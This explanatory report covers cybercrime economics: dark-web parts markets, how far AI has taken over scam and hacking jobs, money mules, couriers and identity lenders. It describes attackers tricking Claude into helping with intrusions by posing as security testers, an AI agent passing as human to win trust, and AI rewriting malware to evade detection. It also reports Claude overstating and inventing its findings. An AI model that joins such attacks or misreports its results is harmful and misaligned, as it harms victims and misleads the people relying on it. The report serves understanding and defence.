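Three studies tested aspects of the idea that anyone with money could assemble a crime from parts, an impression that price lists can give. All three used data from markets that have since changed or closed. According to TU Delft, some people had called the market a "cybercrime IKEA".

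Thomas and colleagues used existing research and their own price checks to find prices for nearly everything, from infected computers (US$100 to US$180 per thousand in the United States and Britain) to Twitter followers. But they left open whether criminals were buying, and they warned that many of the shops were scams or wildly overpriced. They also argued that dependence on suppliers made criminals vulnerable, because a whole scheme can fail when one supplier does, and the end of fake antivirus software fits that argument.

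For *Plug and Prey?*, Rolf van Wegberg and his co-authors studied sales on eight dark-web markets between 2011 and 2017. They used software to sort about 44,000 listings by the part of a crime each one supplied, and estimated minimum sales from buyers' reviews. The table shows some of the results.

| Part of the crime | Listings | Sellers | Minimum revenue (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | 2,076 | 7,864,318 |
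| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | 293 | 286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | 216 | 97,280 |
| Malware | 310 | 162 | 57,598 |
| Exploits (ways to use a software flaw) | 115 | 75 | 17,603 |
| Hosting | 20 | 15 | 1,182 |
| Customer service for victims | None found | None found | None found |

All the parts together, including some not shown, brought in about US$8.5 million in six years, about 93 percent of it from cash-out. By comparison, the FBI put ransomware's takings at more than US$1 billion in 2016 alone. Van Wegberg's team reasoned that such profits should have drawn newcomers into buying the parts and starting up, and that the lack of strong growth in the parts trade pointed to remaining bottlenecks. Another possible explanation for the gap, which the team partly acknowledges, is that criminals were buying elsewhere, because subscriptions, affiliate programmes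 and services in other languages don't suit this kind of market.

Nurmi and colleagues collected 1.8 million victim records that infostealer gangs had released in 2019 and 2020, and found access to some of the same victims on sale at Genesis Market, which the FBI seized in 2023. The median price there for everything taken from one victim's browser, including passwords and logged-in sessions, was US$5. On a second market, the median price of a single account was US$7. Someone who bought one victim's data could therefore make more by reselling the accounts separately, but had to do the sorting and selling. These prices are for individual victims and give little indication of what access to a company costs.

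According to Europol's assessment, big general marketplaces have since been shrinking and closing sooner, partly because their administrators fear the police and partly because some run off with customers' money. Smaller sites that specialise in bank accounts, stolen logins or malware are growing, and forums have become places to recruit and vet people. One marketplace that opened in July 2025 had nearly 64,000 listings by the end of November, so sellers move quickly when a site closes. Europol doesn't measure how much of a crime people buy this way.

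### Which jobs had many sellers

Van Wegberg's team explained their results with transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy things and when they make their own. An open market works well for standard goods, because a buyer who loses one seller can go to another. If the work has to be tailored to one job, a business does better to keep it in-house or give it to someone it trusts.

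Card details, infected computers, bulk accounts, solved CAPTCHAs and cheap articles were all standard goods before generative AI, and a gang could replace their suppliers. Ransom negotiation had to be tailored to each victim, which may be why nobody sold it on the eight markets. Few sellers there offered hosting or exploits, but that doesn't prove either was scarce, since hosting is normally sold by subscription and the most valuable exploits are sold privately.

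Even where there were many sellers, *Plug and Prey?* found that just under 10 percent of them made 80 percent of the revenue. A follow-up study by van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, *Go See a Specialist?*, found that one listing could sell well while an identical one failed. Buyers evidently cared who they were dealing with, so losing a trusted seller could hurt a gang even when hundreds of others offered the same thing.

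The large number of cash-out sellers is also misleading, because most of the best-selling listings in that category were for card numbers and cardholders' details, alongside guides to making money and recruiting mules. A few sellers offered to turn bitcoin into cash, but someone who bought a list of stolen cards still had to find a way to get the money out.

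## Which cybercrime jobs can AI already do?

Gangs once paid people to write spam and answer victims because software did those jobs badly. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fluent messages and usable code in seconds. Criminals use these models widely but still give people much of the work that AI could do, sometimes because people are cheaper and sometimes because a mistake would do too much damage.

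The table shows how far AI had changed eight jobs by mid-2026.

| Job | Effect of AI so far | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Replaces the translator | Paste text in and out |
| First contact and winning victims' trust | Speeds it up, and could replace much of it | Run most of the conversations |
| Closing a fraud or negotiating a ransom | Barely touches it | Nearly everything |
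| Writing malware and other code | Speeds it up, mainly for people who can already program | Decide what to build and spot errors |
| Finding a way in | Replaces much of the searching in a few capable groups | Choose targets |
| Running the intrusion | Replaces most of the hands-on work in a few groups | Approve key steps and check results |
| Customer support | Barely touches it | Nearly everything |
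| Administration | Speeds up some routine tasks | Organise and supervise |

### Talking to victims

The best evidence on conversation comes from romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends or courts a victim online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers send the messages under threat of violence. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The insiders included 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

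Low-level workers contact strangers, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They then spend weeks or months winning the trust of the rest. Once a victim trusts them, the workers have to hand the conversation to a manager, who talks the victim into investing.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust. The other 13 percent were upper management, who handled the investment stage, set strategy, laundered the money and ran the technical systems. Personnel staff confirmed these numbers, but other compounds may differ.

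AI was already helping with the kind of work most of the 260 did. In 34 interviews from late 2024 into 2025, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in drafts to improve the tone, or victims' messages to get suggested replies. Translation is the job AI has most clearly taken over. Workers used ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, so a syndicate no longer needs a speaker of each language.

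No insider described a compound that had fully automated trust-building. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Those workers could not leave or bargain for a wage, so AI could be good enough for the job long before a syndicate had a reason to switch. Gressel and colleagues expect cheaper models and more raids on compounds to change that.

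The researchers also tested whether AI could win someone's trust. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22. Each volunteer texted with two partners for a week, believing both were people. One was a person recruited from the university and given six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that imitated a person's texting habits.

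On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four). Volunteers also rated the AI partner higher on trust questionnaires (p = 0.007).

These percentages are weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings. The AI agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so the choice of app may explain some of the gap. The volunteers also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger. The human partners lacked a scammer's months of practice, so a real syndicate might have done better than 18 percent.

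The trial does show that an AI agent can pass as a person for a week. A few volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the AI only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI.

AI companies will struggle to block this use, because friendly messages look harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. None of the tools correctly identified any of them, though one, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 percent of a comparison set of tax scams.

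If a syndicate automated the messages, it would also need fewer of its 40 managers, since some of them spend their time supervising and disciplining the workers. It would still need the people who close the fraud. Across all 145 interviews, insiders said syndicates trust this stage only to their most skilled staff, because one error can waste weeks of work. Closers have to improvise when a victim resists or asks for their money back. In the capacity model, more victims ready to invest would raise a syndicate's takings only until its closers had as many as they could handle.

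### Code, customer support and administration

Open cybercrime forums attract a different crowd, from curious novices to small criminal businesses. Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde studied how these people use AI. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and later read another 575 from a sample that ran to July 2026.

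Researchers found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Members who could already program saved time on ordinary code. Novices gained little, because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong and could already get ready-made scripts that worked. Many members were excited by "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety limits, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one.

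Many forum members began using Claude for coding after January 2026, at about the same time as the ordinary software industry. They mostly used it for general programming. Members would announce a finished AI-assisted project, then complain that they couldn't make money from it. This fits the idea that writing malware is a barrier to entry but not the bottleneck.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic, which makes Claude, chose the case because it was notable, so the case doesn't show how often novices succeed.

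Hughes and colleagues also looked for AI in the dull logistics that limit many cybercrime businesses. Up to the end of 2025, they found no market for AI services that would set up servers, manage networks of infected computers or handle cash-outs. They think one would have appeared if such services had worked, because forum members usually sell or share tools that work. In 2026, members began to discuss AI agents, mostly for routine administration and maintenance and for running bots.

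A criminal service could use chatbots to answer routine customer questions, as legitimate companies do, but there was little sign of this on the forums. When forum owners added chatbots to their own sites, some members objected that they came there to talk to people.

A more advanced example of automated administration comes from outside cybercrime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who spread propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator used Claude to write staff contracts and job descriptions, score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. A criminal business could use similar help, though in this case a person still ran the operation and the station still had employees.

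AI made the most difference on the forums where people were already automating. Members used it to run fake social media accounts, fill websites with text to attract advertising money, and produce material for romance scams and other small frauds. They still spent a lot of time editing the output to stop platforms from detecting it. Some romance scammers complained that potential victims had become warier of automated messages or were talking to chatbots instead.

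### Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two hypothetical futures. In one, the **Stand-Alone Complex** (a name taken from an anime series), criminals could buy a whole gang's work as a package of AI agents. AI would change the industry as much as crime-as-a-service did, and most of the remaining human work would require less skill.

In **Vibercrime**, criminals adopt AI piecemeal and their businesses stay much the same. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means asking a chatbot for a program and barely looking at the code. Skilled criminals save some time, and newcomers sell fragile products they don't understand.

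By mid-2026, Hughes and colleagues thought coding looked like Vibercrime, and they saw "glimmers" of the Stand-Alone Complex in the large bot operations that were trying to outwit social media platforms and search engines.

Hughes and colleagues' finding of little disruption and the 87 percent figure from Myanmar can both be right. Scam compounds depend on conversation, which language models are good at, whereas much of the forum study concerns hacking, where ready-made tools had already replaced most of the skilled work. Hughes and colleagues also say that their data give little insight into professional fraud operations or closed groups. The 87 percent is the share of staff whose work looks easy to automate, not the share that AI has replaced, and Gressel and colleagues found no compound that had automated the whole scam.

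Gressel and colleagues think full automation is probably inevitable once syndicates see rivals profiting from it, but Hughes and colleagues expect obstacles, including safety limits on models and a shrinking supply of victims who will trust a stranger's message. Safety limits may not do much to stop romance-baiting, since the moderation tools didn't recognise it, but a shortage of trusting victims would affect scam compounds as much as anyone.

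### Running an intrusion

The strongest claims about AI replacing skilled criminals come from Anthropic's investigations of its own users. In September 2025 it detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

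People chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. The group's software then split the attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude, which mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Human operators approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take.

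Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to keep.

If those two reviews were the only human work, one operator could supervise between 16 and 68 intrusions in an eight-hour day. GTG-1002 achieved far fewer, so its operators' time was probably not the main limit. Most of its attempts failed, and Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Operators therefore had to check everything it reported.

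The campaign went further than the extortion operation Anthropic had reported in August 2025. The attacker in that case also used Claude Code on a large scale, but people directed the operation throughout.

The 80 to 90 percent figure warrants caution. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, so it can't include work people did elsewhere, such as planning or most of the effort of building the attack software. Hughes and colleagues point out that AI companies generally don't publish the data behind these reports. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate in the espionage campaign, and warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

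Anthropic has such an incentive too, since it sells AI and advises defenders to use it. But it also has reasons not to advertise that spies use its product, and it volunteered the failures and the invented results. Its account is probably reliable about what Claude did, and less reliable about what share of the operation Claude carried out.

### Newer cases

Anthropic found more groups working in a similar way between December 2025 and August 2026.

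- A Russian espionage group automated the upkeep of its malware. AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect it, and rewrote it until they no longer did. This was once continuous work for a programmer.
- A group in China, which included two undergraduates, had AI search for flaws in network and security equipment around the clock. One of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.
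- Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private, broke into a software company and reached the data of about 200 of its customers.
- A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. Of 42 targets, the activist got into at least 14.

The activist's campaign is the best evidence that one person can now do a team's work. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but the other cases support this less well. One of the Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and the Russian group already belonged to a capable state operation. Anthropic also says it picked these cases for being notable rather than typical.

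A broader sample shows a more modest change. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify what each account had asked Claude to do. Of these accounts, 560 sought help writing malware, while only 54, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

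Most of these people therefore used AI to prepare attacks rather than run them. The low figure doesn't prove AI is bad at running intrusions, because many users may never have got inside a network. The balance was shifting toward running attacks. Between the first and second halves of the year, Guru and colleagues recorded 12 percent less activity in the category that includes malware writing and 8.9 percent more searching for user accounts on victims' systems.

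They also report that the share of accounts posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33 to 56 percent. However, they devised the risk score themselves and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail.

Hughes and colleagues looked at forum posts from much of the same period and found no major disruption of hacking. The difference is partly because state groups and closed criminal circles rarely discuss their methods on open forums. Methods may also take time to spread. Anthropic says anyone can now download software that does much of what GTG-1002's software did, and that two of the groups it investigated used such software. If ordinary criminals can get the same results with it, signs of that should start to appear on the forums.

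### The jobs left to people

Even in highly automated operations, people usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. These tasks take little time compared with the hacking, but a mistake in any of them can waste the rest of the work. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, a person directed every step, so more automation didn't necessarily mean more harm.

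Ransom negotiation is probably in the same category. There is little direct evidence on whether AI can do it, but it resembles the last stage of romance-baiting because large sums are at stake and the victim may resist or stall. A gang that has spent weeks getting into a company's network has good reason to keep an experienced person in charge of the negotiation, perhaps with AI drafting the replies.

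Automation has also created work, because criminals need access to the best models and the models' owners ban them when they notice. Forum members resell accounts and look for ways around usage limits, while scammers take money for Claude subscriptions they never deliver. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month using stolen access keys. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that connected customers to a different model, and stole their login details.

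Some of the remaining work is physical. Hughes and colleagues noticed much more discussion in 2026 of phone farms, which are collections of real handsets that make bots look like ordinary users. People have to buy the phones and keep them running. People are also still needed to turn the proceeds of cybercrime into spendable money.

Talking to victims also requires accounts registered under a legal identity, and an AI system that took over the messages would still need them. A Malaysian trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers in the survivor's compound registered their social media profiles with identities the syndicate had bought.

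## Why does fraud still need money mules and couriers?

A thief with a stolen bank password can usually transfer the money, but the bank may reverse the transfer, and the receiving account is in somebody's name. Fraudsters still use mules and couriers for **cash-out**, which means turning stolen access or balances into money they can spend, even though software now does much of the earlier work.

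### Why a stolen password is not yet money

Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), explain the problem in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* They write about the US, where a federal rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to US$50, and most banks refund the whole amount.

Florêncio and Herley argue that because banks promise to refund stolen money, they must be able to reverse any payment that needs only a password. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, any customer could move her savings to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and claim a refund. Irreversible payments, such as a cashier's cheque or a Western Union transfer, require the customer to appear in person, show identification and sign.

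This is an inference about how banks work, but the cited thefts fit it. In five cases the journalist Brian Krebs reported, thieves took about US$5 million from small businesses and a charity, and banks blocked or recovered about US$4 million of it.

A thief would have trouble collecting the money in an account under a false name. In the United States, opening one took a government ID, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch, usually on camera. Banks also quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. If an account clears five transfers before that happens, the thief needs a new one for every five stolen passwords. Stealing small amounts to avoid notice doesn't help much. To have an even chance of taking US$10,000 unnoticed in a thousand transfers of US$10, the thief would need each transfer to have less than a 0.07 percent chance of discovery.

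So the thief looks for someone who already has an account. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends US$9,000 from a stolen account to a mule, who keeps a 10 percent commission and wires on the rest.

| | Before the bank discovers the theft | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | −US$9,000 | US$0 |
| Mule | +US$900 | −US$8,100 |
| Thief | +US$8,100 | +US$8,100 |

The bank refunds its customer and takes the stolen US$9,000 back from the mule, who has already sent most of it away. The thief's profit therefore comes from the mule, or from a bank if the mule can't pay. The thief needs a mule who is willing to receive a payment that the bank can reverse and send one that it can't.

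### Are mules scarcer than passwords?

Florêncio and Herley argue that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits online bank theft. Researchers watching a single network of infected computers saw it collect 8,310 banking logins in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them received only one transfer. At one transfer each, a gang would need about 300,000 mules a year to use the logins from that network. Cisco, which sells security products, suggested that stolen logins might outnumber mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1.

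If they are right, thieves are in the same position as the phishing gang in the capacity model, and making passwords harder to steal might not reduce the amount they take.

The argument that thieves need mules is stronger than the evidence that mules are the scarcest thing they need. Florêncio and Herley name the banks' fraud detection as another possible bottleneck, and the two are hard to separate because faster detection uses up mules faster. They also note that sellers offered stolen logins for 5 percent of the account balance or less, and reason that emptying the account must be the valuable part of the work. But they warn in the same article that many such offers are dishonest and that no published study had observed a sale. The asking prices are therefore a poor guide to how scarce mules are.

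According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs raised a different objection, that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for such losses. This weakens the claim that thieves are really robbing the mules, but not the claim that thieves need mules, because banks reversed much of the money in the business cases too.

### What happened when sellers lost their banks

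Criminals who sell counterfeit goods have a different cash-out problem, because their customers pay willingly by card. To accept those payments, the seller needs a merchant account with a bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes that sold counterfeit drugs and software through spam and other abusive advertising. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had found that three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95 percent of the spam they examined.

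They had argued that this made banks a good place to intervene. A spammer could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank could take weeks. Banks that accept risky merchants also commonly withhold 10 percent of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and a merchant who loses the account can lose that money too.

From late 2010, brand owners and card networks began doing roughly what the researchers had suggested. A brand owner would buy from a counterfeit site and report the sale to Visa or MasterCard, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained data on which accounts had drawn complaints, and kept placing orders of their own. The table shows what happened to the next order after a merchant account was no longer used.

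| Next order | Accounts without a complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Never succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Most sellers who drew a complaint found another bank, and the share who could no longer take payments was only slightly higher than among sellers who drew none. Switching could still be expensive, because the money a seller forfeited at the old bank often exceeded US$1 million.

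Counterfeit software was the exception. Orders stopped going through on 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 4 of the 32 drug accounts. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked because one large manufacturer went after every software programme and then after each new account the programmes opened. Banks had little reason to take on a client certain to bring trouble. One programme told its affiliates it was closing while it looked for another processor, and about a week later a forum member wrote that all the others had closed too. Some of the disruption was coincidental, because a Latvian bank that had handled these sales was caught up in a banking crisis at about the same time.

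Payment was therefore a bottleneck as long as somebody kept closing accounts faster than the sellers could replace them. This works well for merchant accounts because there are few of them and each handles a lot of sales. A mule account handles very little money, so a gang that recruits steadily is barely affected when one is closed. Even the drug sellers adapted, partly by using more human labour. Fourteen programmes held some orders until someone had telephoned the customer, which made undercover purchases harder.

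### The Fraudster's Trilemma

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) generalises this pattern into the **Fraudster's Trilemma**, which holds that an organised gang can't have large scale, low cost and dispersed cash-out all at once. He and Loh work on fraud prevention at Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia.

Fraud still needs money mules and couriers because software makes it cheap to add fake accounts, but not to add places to take the money out. A gang writes its software once and can run it on ten thousand fake accounts for almost the same cost as on a thousand. Each of these places, such as a mule's bank account or a dishonest shop, has to pass its own identity check or needs its own recruit. The hundredth place costs about as much to set up as the first, and may cost more if suitable people are running out.

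Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang runs 1,000 fake accounts that cost US$1 each and bring in US$20 each, and that every cash-out point costs US$200. If 100 accounts share each cash-out point, the gang needs ten points and makes a profit of US$17,000. But 100 accounts paying the same cash-out point are easy to spot. If the gang limits each point to ten accounts, it needs 100 points, which cost US$20,000, and it loses US$1,000.

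He and Loh conclude that gangs will usually accept the risk and send their money through a few points. They tested a detector based on this idea on two frauds against their own platform in 2025. In the first, thousands of fake passengers used promotional codes to pay for fictitious trips with colluding drivers. On one day at the peak of the fraud, 3,322 of the 3,337 fake passengers that reviewers had identified were linked to 84 drivers. In the second, a gang used stolen cards to fund fake accounts and spent the balances at fewer than ten colluding merchants.

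Both cases come from one company, which could study only the frauds it noticed. It might have missed a gang that spread its cash-out widely, and He and Loh acknowledge that their detector could miss one. They present the trilemma as a formal version of a pattern earlier researchers had repeatedly observed. The trilemma is an argument about costs, so it can fail if those costs change.

Banks freeze accounts so quickly that gangs stealing from bank accounts have to spread the money across mules who each receive one transfer. Deception keeps these mules cheap, because each one works for a commission and is left with the debt. The gang therefore has to give up scale, as Florêncio and Herley describe.

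### Who the mules are

Europol coordinates a yearly operation against money mules with national police forces and banks. The table combines the results from Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Arrest 1800 in Major Money Laundering Crackdown* for 2021 and the European Banking Federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* for 2022 and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* for 2023.

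| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | About 1,800 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

These totals show that gangs keep finding mules by the thousand. They don't show whether mules are becoming more or less common, because they depend on how hard the police looked and which countries took part. Police also identified between 23 and 57 mules for every recruiter. Recruiters may be scarcer than mules, or they may just be better at hiding.

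Many of the mules in the 2021 operation were students, immigrants or people short of money, and recruiters often approached them on social media with job adverts. Many didn't know they were working for criminals. According to Florêncio and Herley, the job might have a title such as "clearing agent" or "account manager" for a foreign firm, and the employer always wants the money sent on urgently.

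Some gangs target vulnerable people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Arrests 1000 Suspected Money Mules* lists methods that Europol had seen by 2023, including forcing people who had fled the war in Ukraine to open accounts and posing as bank officials to persuade elderly people to open them.

The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a gang that allegedly used software to place bets in bulk through online gambling accounts, but still needed people to open bank accounts. Police found more than 5,000 stolen identities. The gang first opened bank accounts with Spanish citizens' personal data. Later it brought in Ukrainian women who had temporary protection in Spain, accompanied them while they opened accounts, and sent them back to Ukraine shortly afterwards. Police identified 55 victims. The article doesn't say why the gang changed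 its method, but stolen data alone was evidently not enough.

### Why send a courier?

When a fraudster persuades an elderly woman to withdraw her savings and give them to a stranger at the door, she does the mule's most difficult job herself by getting the money out of the bank with her own card and identification. Because she withdraws cash, the bank has no fraudulent transfer to reverse and no receiving account to freeze. The gang only needs someone to collect the money.

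Like sending a courier, a bank transfer costs fraudsters money if it uses up a mule account. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the mule's commission on US$9,000 was US$900. The fraudsters in Pennsylvania collected a similar sum for the price of a rideshare, plus whatever they paid the man who received the package. However, a courier can visit only one house at a time, and the police may be waiting there.

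Whether fraudsters use a courier also depends on the victim. *The Grandparent Scam* (Espinoza, 2024) describes fraudsters who ask for cash by courier but may use a payment app if the grandparent is comfortable with one. Some keep the victim on the phone until they have the money so that relatives cannot intervene.

Espinoza's main idea is **human layering**, in which fraudsters pass an errand through a series of people, much as money launderers pass funds through a series of transactions to hide where they came from. Each person separates the organiser from the crime, and each may live in a different police force's area, so the investigation can cost more than any one force is willing to spend. A courier may be driving under a ride-hailing account that someone else obtained through another fraud, so the company's records would identify the wrong person.

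Espinoza relies mainly on one case, the shooting of the Uber driver in Ohio, so the argument explains why layering is useful to fraudsters but not how common it is.

A more recent arrest shows how little contact the organiser needs with the courier. On 14 October 2026, Latvian police detained a man born in 1959 who, they said, had collected cash from fraud victims and taken some of it out of the country. He said he had accepted a job with a foreign company and had never met his employer. He received instructions by telephone and messaging app, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). Police said that several people had put money into a fraudulent investment platform that July after seeing adverts with AI-generated videos and images of public officials recommending it. The adverts could reach thousands of people online, but somebody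 still had to travel to collect the cash.

### Can fraudsters do without them?

Cryptocurrency comes closest to replacing the mule. In romance-baiting, the victim can buy coins and send them directly to the fraudster, who needs no bank account to receive them. Cryptocurrency is less useful to a thief who has only a stolen password, because buying coins with the victim's balance usually requires an exchange account in somebody's name, and the bank may still reverse the payment.

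The criminals also have to turn the coins into ordinary money unless they can spend them directly. People still run the desks that exchange coins for cash, but one desk can serve many gangs. Fewer people are therefore needed for each stolen dollar, a change that owes little to AI. According to He and Loh, needing fewer people may weaken their trilemma at exchanges with lax controls.

Guarantee marketplaces let fraud gangs hire money launderers they have never met. The best known was Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language market that ran on the messaging app Telegram. Such a market holds the buyer's payment until the seller has delivered. This partly makes up for the lack of enforceable contracts, which Florêncio and Herley thought would make it hard for criminal markets to mature. The launderers still need bank accounts, mules or cash of their own, so these markets make individual launderers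 easier to replace but don't remove the need for them.

Fake identities could replace the account holder altogether. Europol warned in 2023 that criminals were using AI to invent people who could pass the identity checks for online accounts. Florêncio and Herley's earlier argument assumed that a new customer had to visit a branch. If software can open an account from anywhere, a gang no longer needs to recruit a person for each one, and the cost that the trilemma depends on starts to fall.

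There is little sign of this in British fraud losses so far. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* reports that identity fraud losses fell by 12 percent in 2025, from £61.5 million to £54 million. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, credits better prevention. The figure is weak evidence about mules, though, because the loss may be recorded under whatever fraud produced the money if a gang uses an invented person's account only to receive it. The gang would also have to keep opening new accounts, because a fake customer's account is no harder to freeze than a real one.

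AI has probably helped fraudsters more with their other problem, the bank's power to reverse a payment. When a thief uses a stolen password, banks refund the customer because the customer didn't make the payment. If a cloned voice or a well-written message persuades the customer to make it, the case is harder for the bank to resolve. In Britain, losses from payments the customer never authorised, mostly card fraud, fell by 5 percent in 2025 to £703.4 million, while losses from transfers that victims were tricked into making rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). These figures don't separate out frauds that used AI, and fraudsters were tricking people into transfers long before AI.

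The stolen money still has to go somewhere. In the Singapore fraud it went to a mule account, and the cybercrime forums had no market for AI cash-out services by the end of 2025.

AI might loosen the limit by helping gangs recruit more mules. The Latvian courier took instructions from people he never met, and a chatbot could send similar messages to hundreds of applicants at once. This would help gangs a good deal if they are short of recruiters. But faster recruiting would also use up the supply of willing people, and banks could offset much of the gain by closing mule accounts sooner.

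## Why do remote attackers need insiders and account holders?

Fraudsters usually need a mule's bank account only long enough to move a payment. Other attackers may want to use an employee's login, a home address or an entire work history for years. Attackers can't make up for lacking these with skill, since a programmer in China may be better at a job than the American whose name is on the contract, but the employer will send the laptop and salary only to the American.

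### What an identity check establishes

An employer, bank or online platform that checks who someone is usually wants to know whether the claimed identity belongs to a real person, and whether the applicant is that person. Staff or software compare the applicant's documents with official records, and the applicant's face with the documents. The company checks carefully once, then mostly trusts whoever has the password and the device.

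An outsider can pass the check with a stolen identity, whose owner is a victim and not an intermediary. The outsider can instead use an *identity lender*, an account holder who knowingly lets someone else use their name and documents.

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland was an identity lender. In March 2023 he interviewed online with the chief executive of a Virginia technology company and showed his own driving licence and US passport. The company hired him as a developer and put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* (2025), Vong had no degree or software experience. A man in Shenyang, China, who was probably North Korean, did the work through Vong's laptop. Between 2021 and 2024 at least 13 companies hired Vong and paid over US$970,000 in salary. A judge sentenced him to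 15 months in prison.

The identity check in Vong's interview correctly confirmed that he was who he claimed to be and was a US citizen, as the job required, but it could not show who would do the work.

Outsiders can also rent identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities to get hired on freelance platforms. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in three US states to host computers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* (2026). He received a five-year sentence.

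Remote attackers also pay to use accounts that real people have already established. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes North Korean workers paying Americans for the use of their social media and professional networking accounts, which often contain years of legitimate activity. AI can write a convincing profile in seconds, but it can't give a new account that history.

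### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad, many of them to China, to get remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90 percent of what they earn. Sanctions would stop nearly any American company from knowingly hiring them.

The scheme has three main roles. The *overseas worker* applies for the job and does it. The *identity lender* provides a name and sometimes appears in person, though workers often use stolen names instead. The *host* receives the employer's laptop at an American address, installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, and keeps it running. A house full of such machines is called a "laptop farm".

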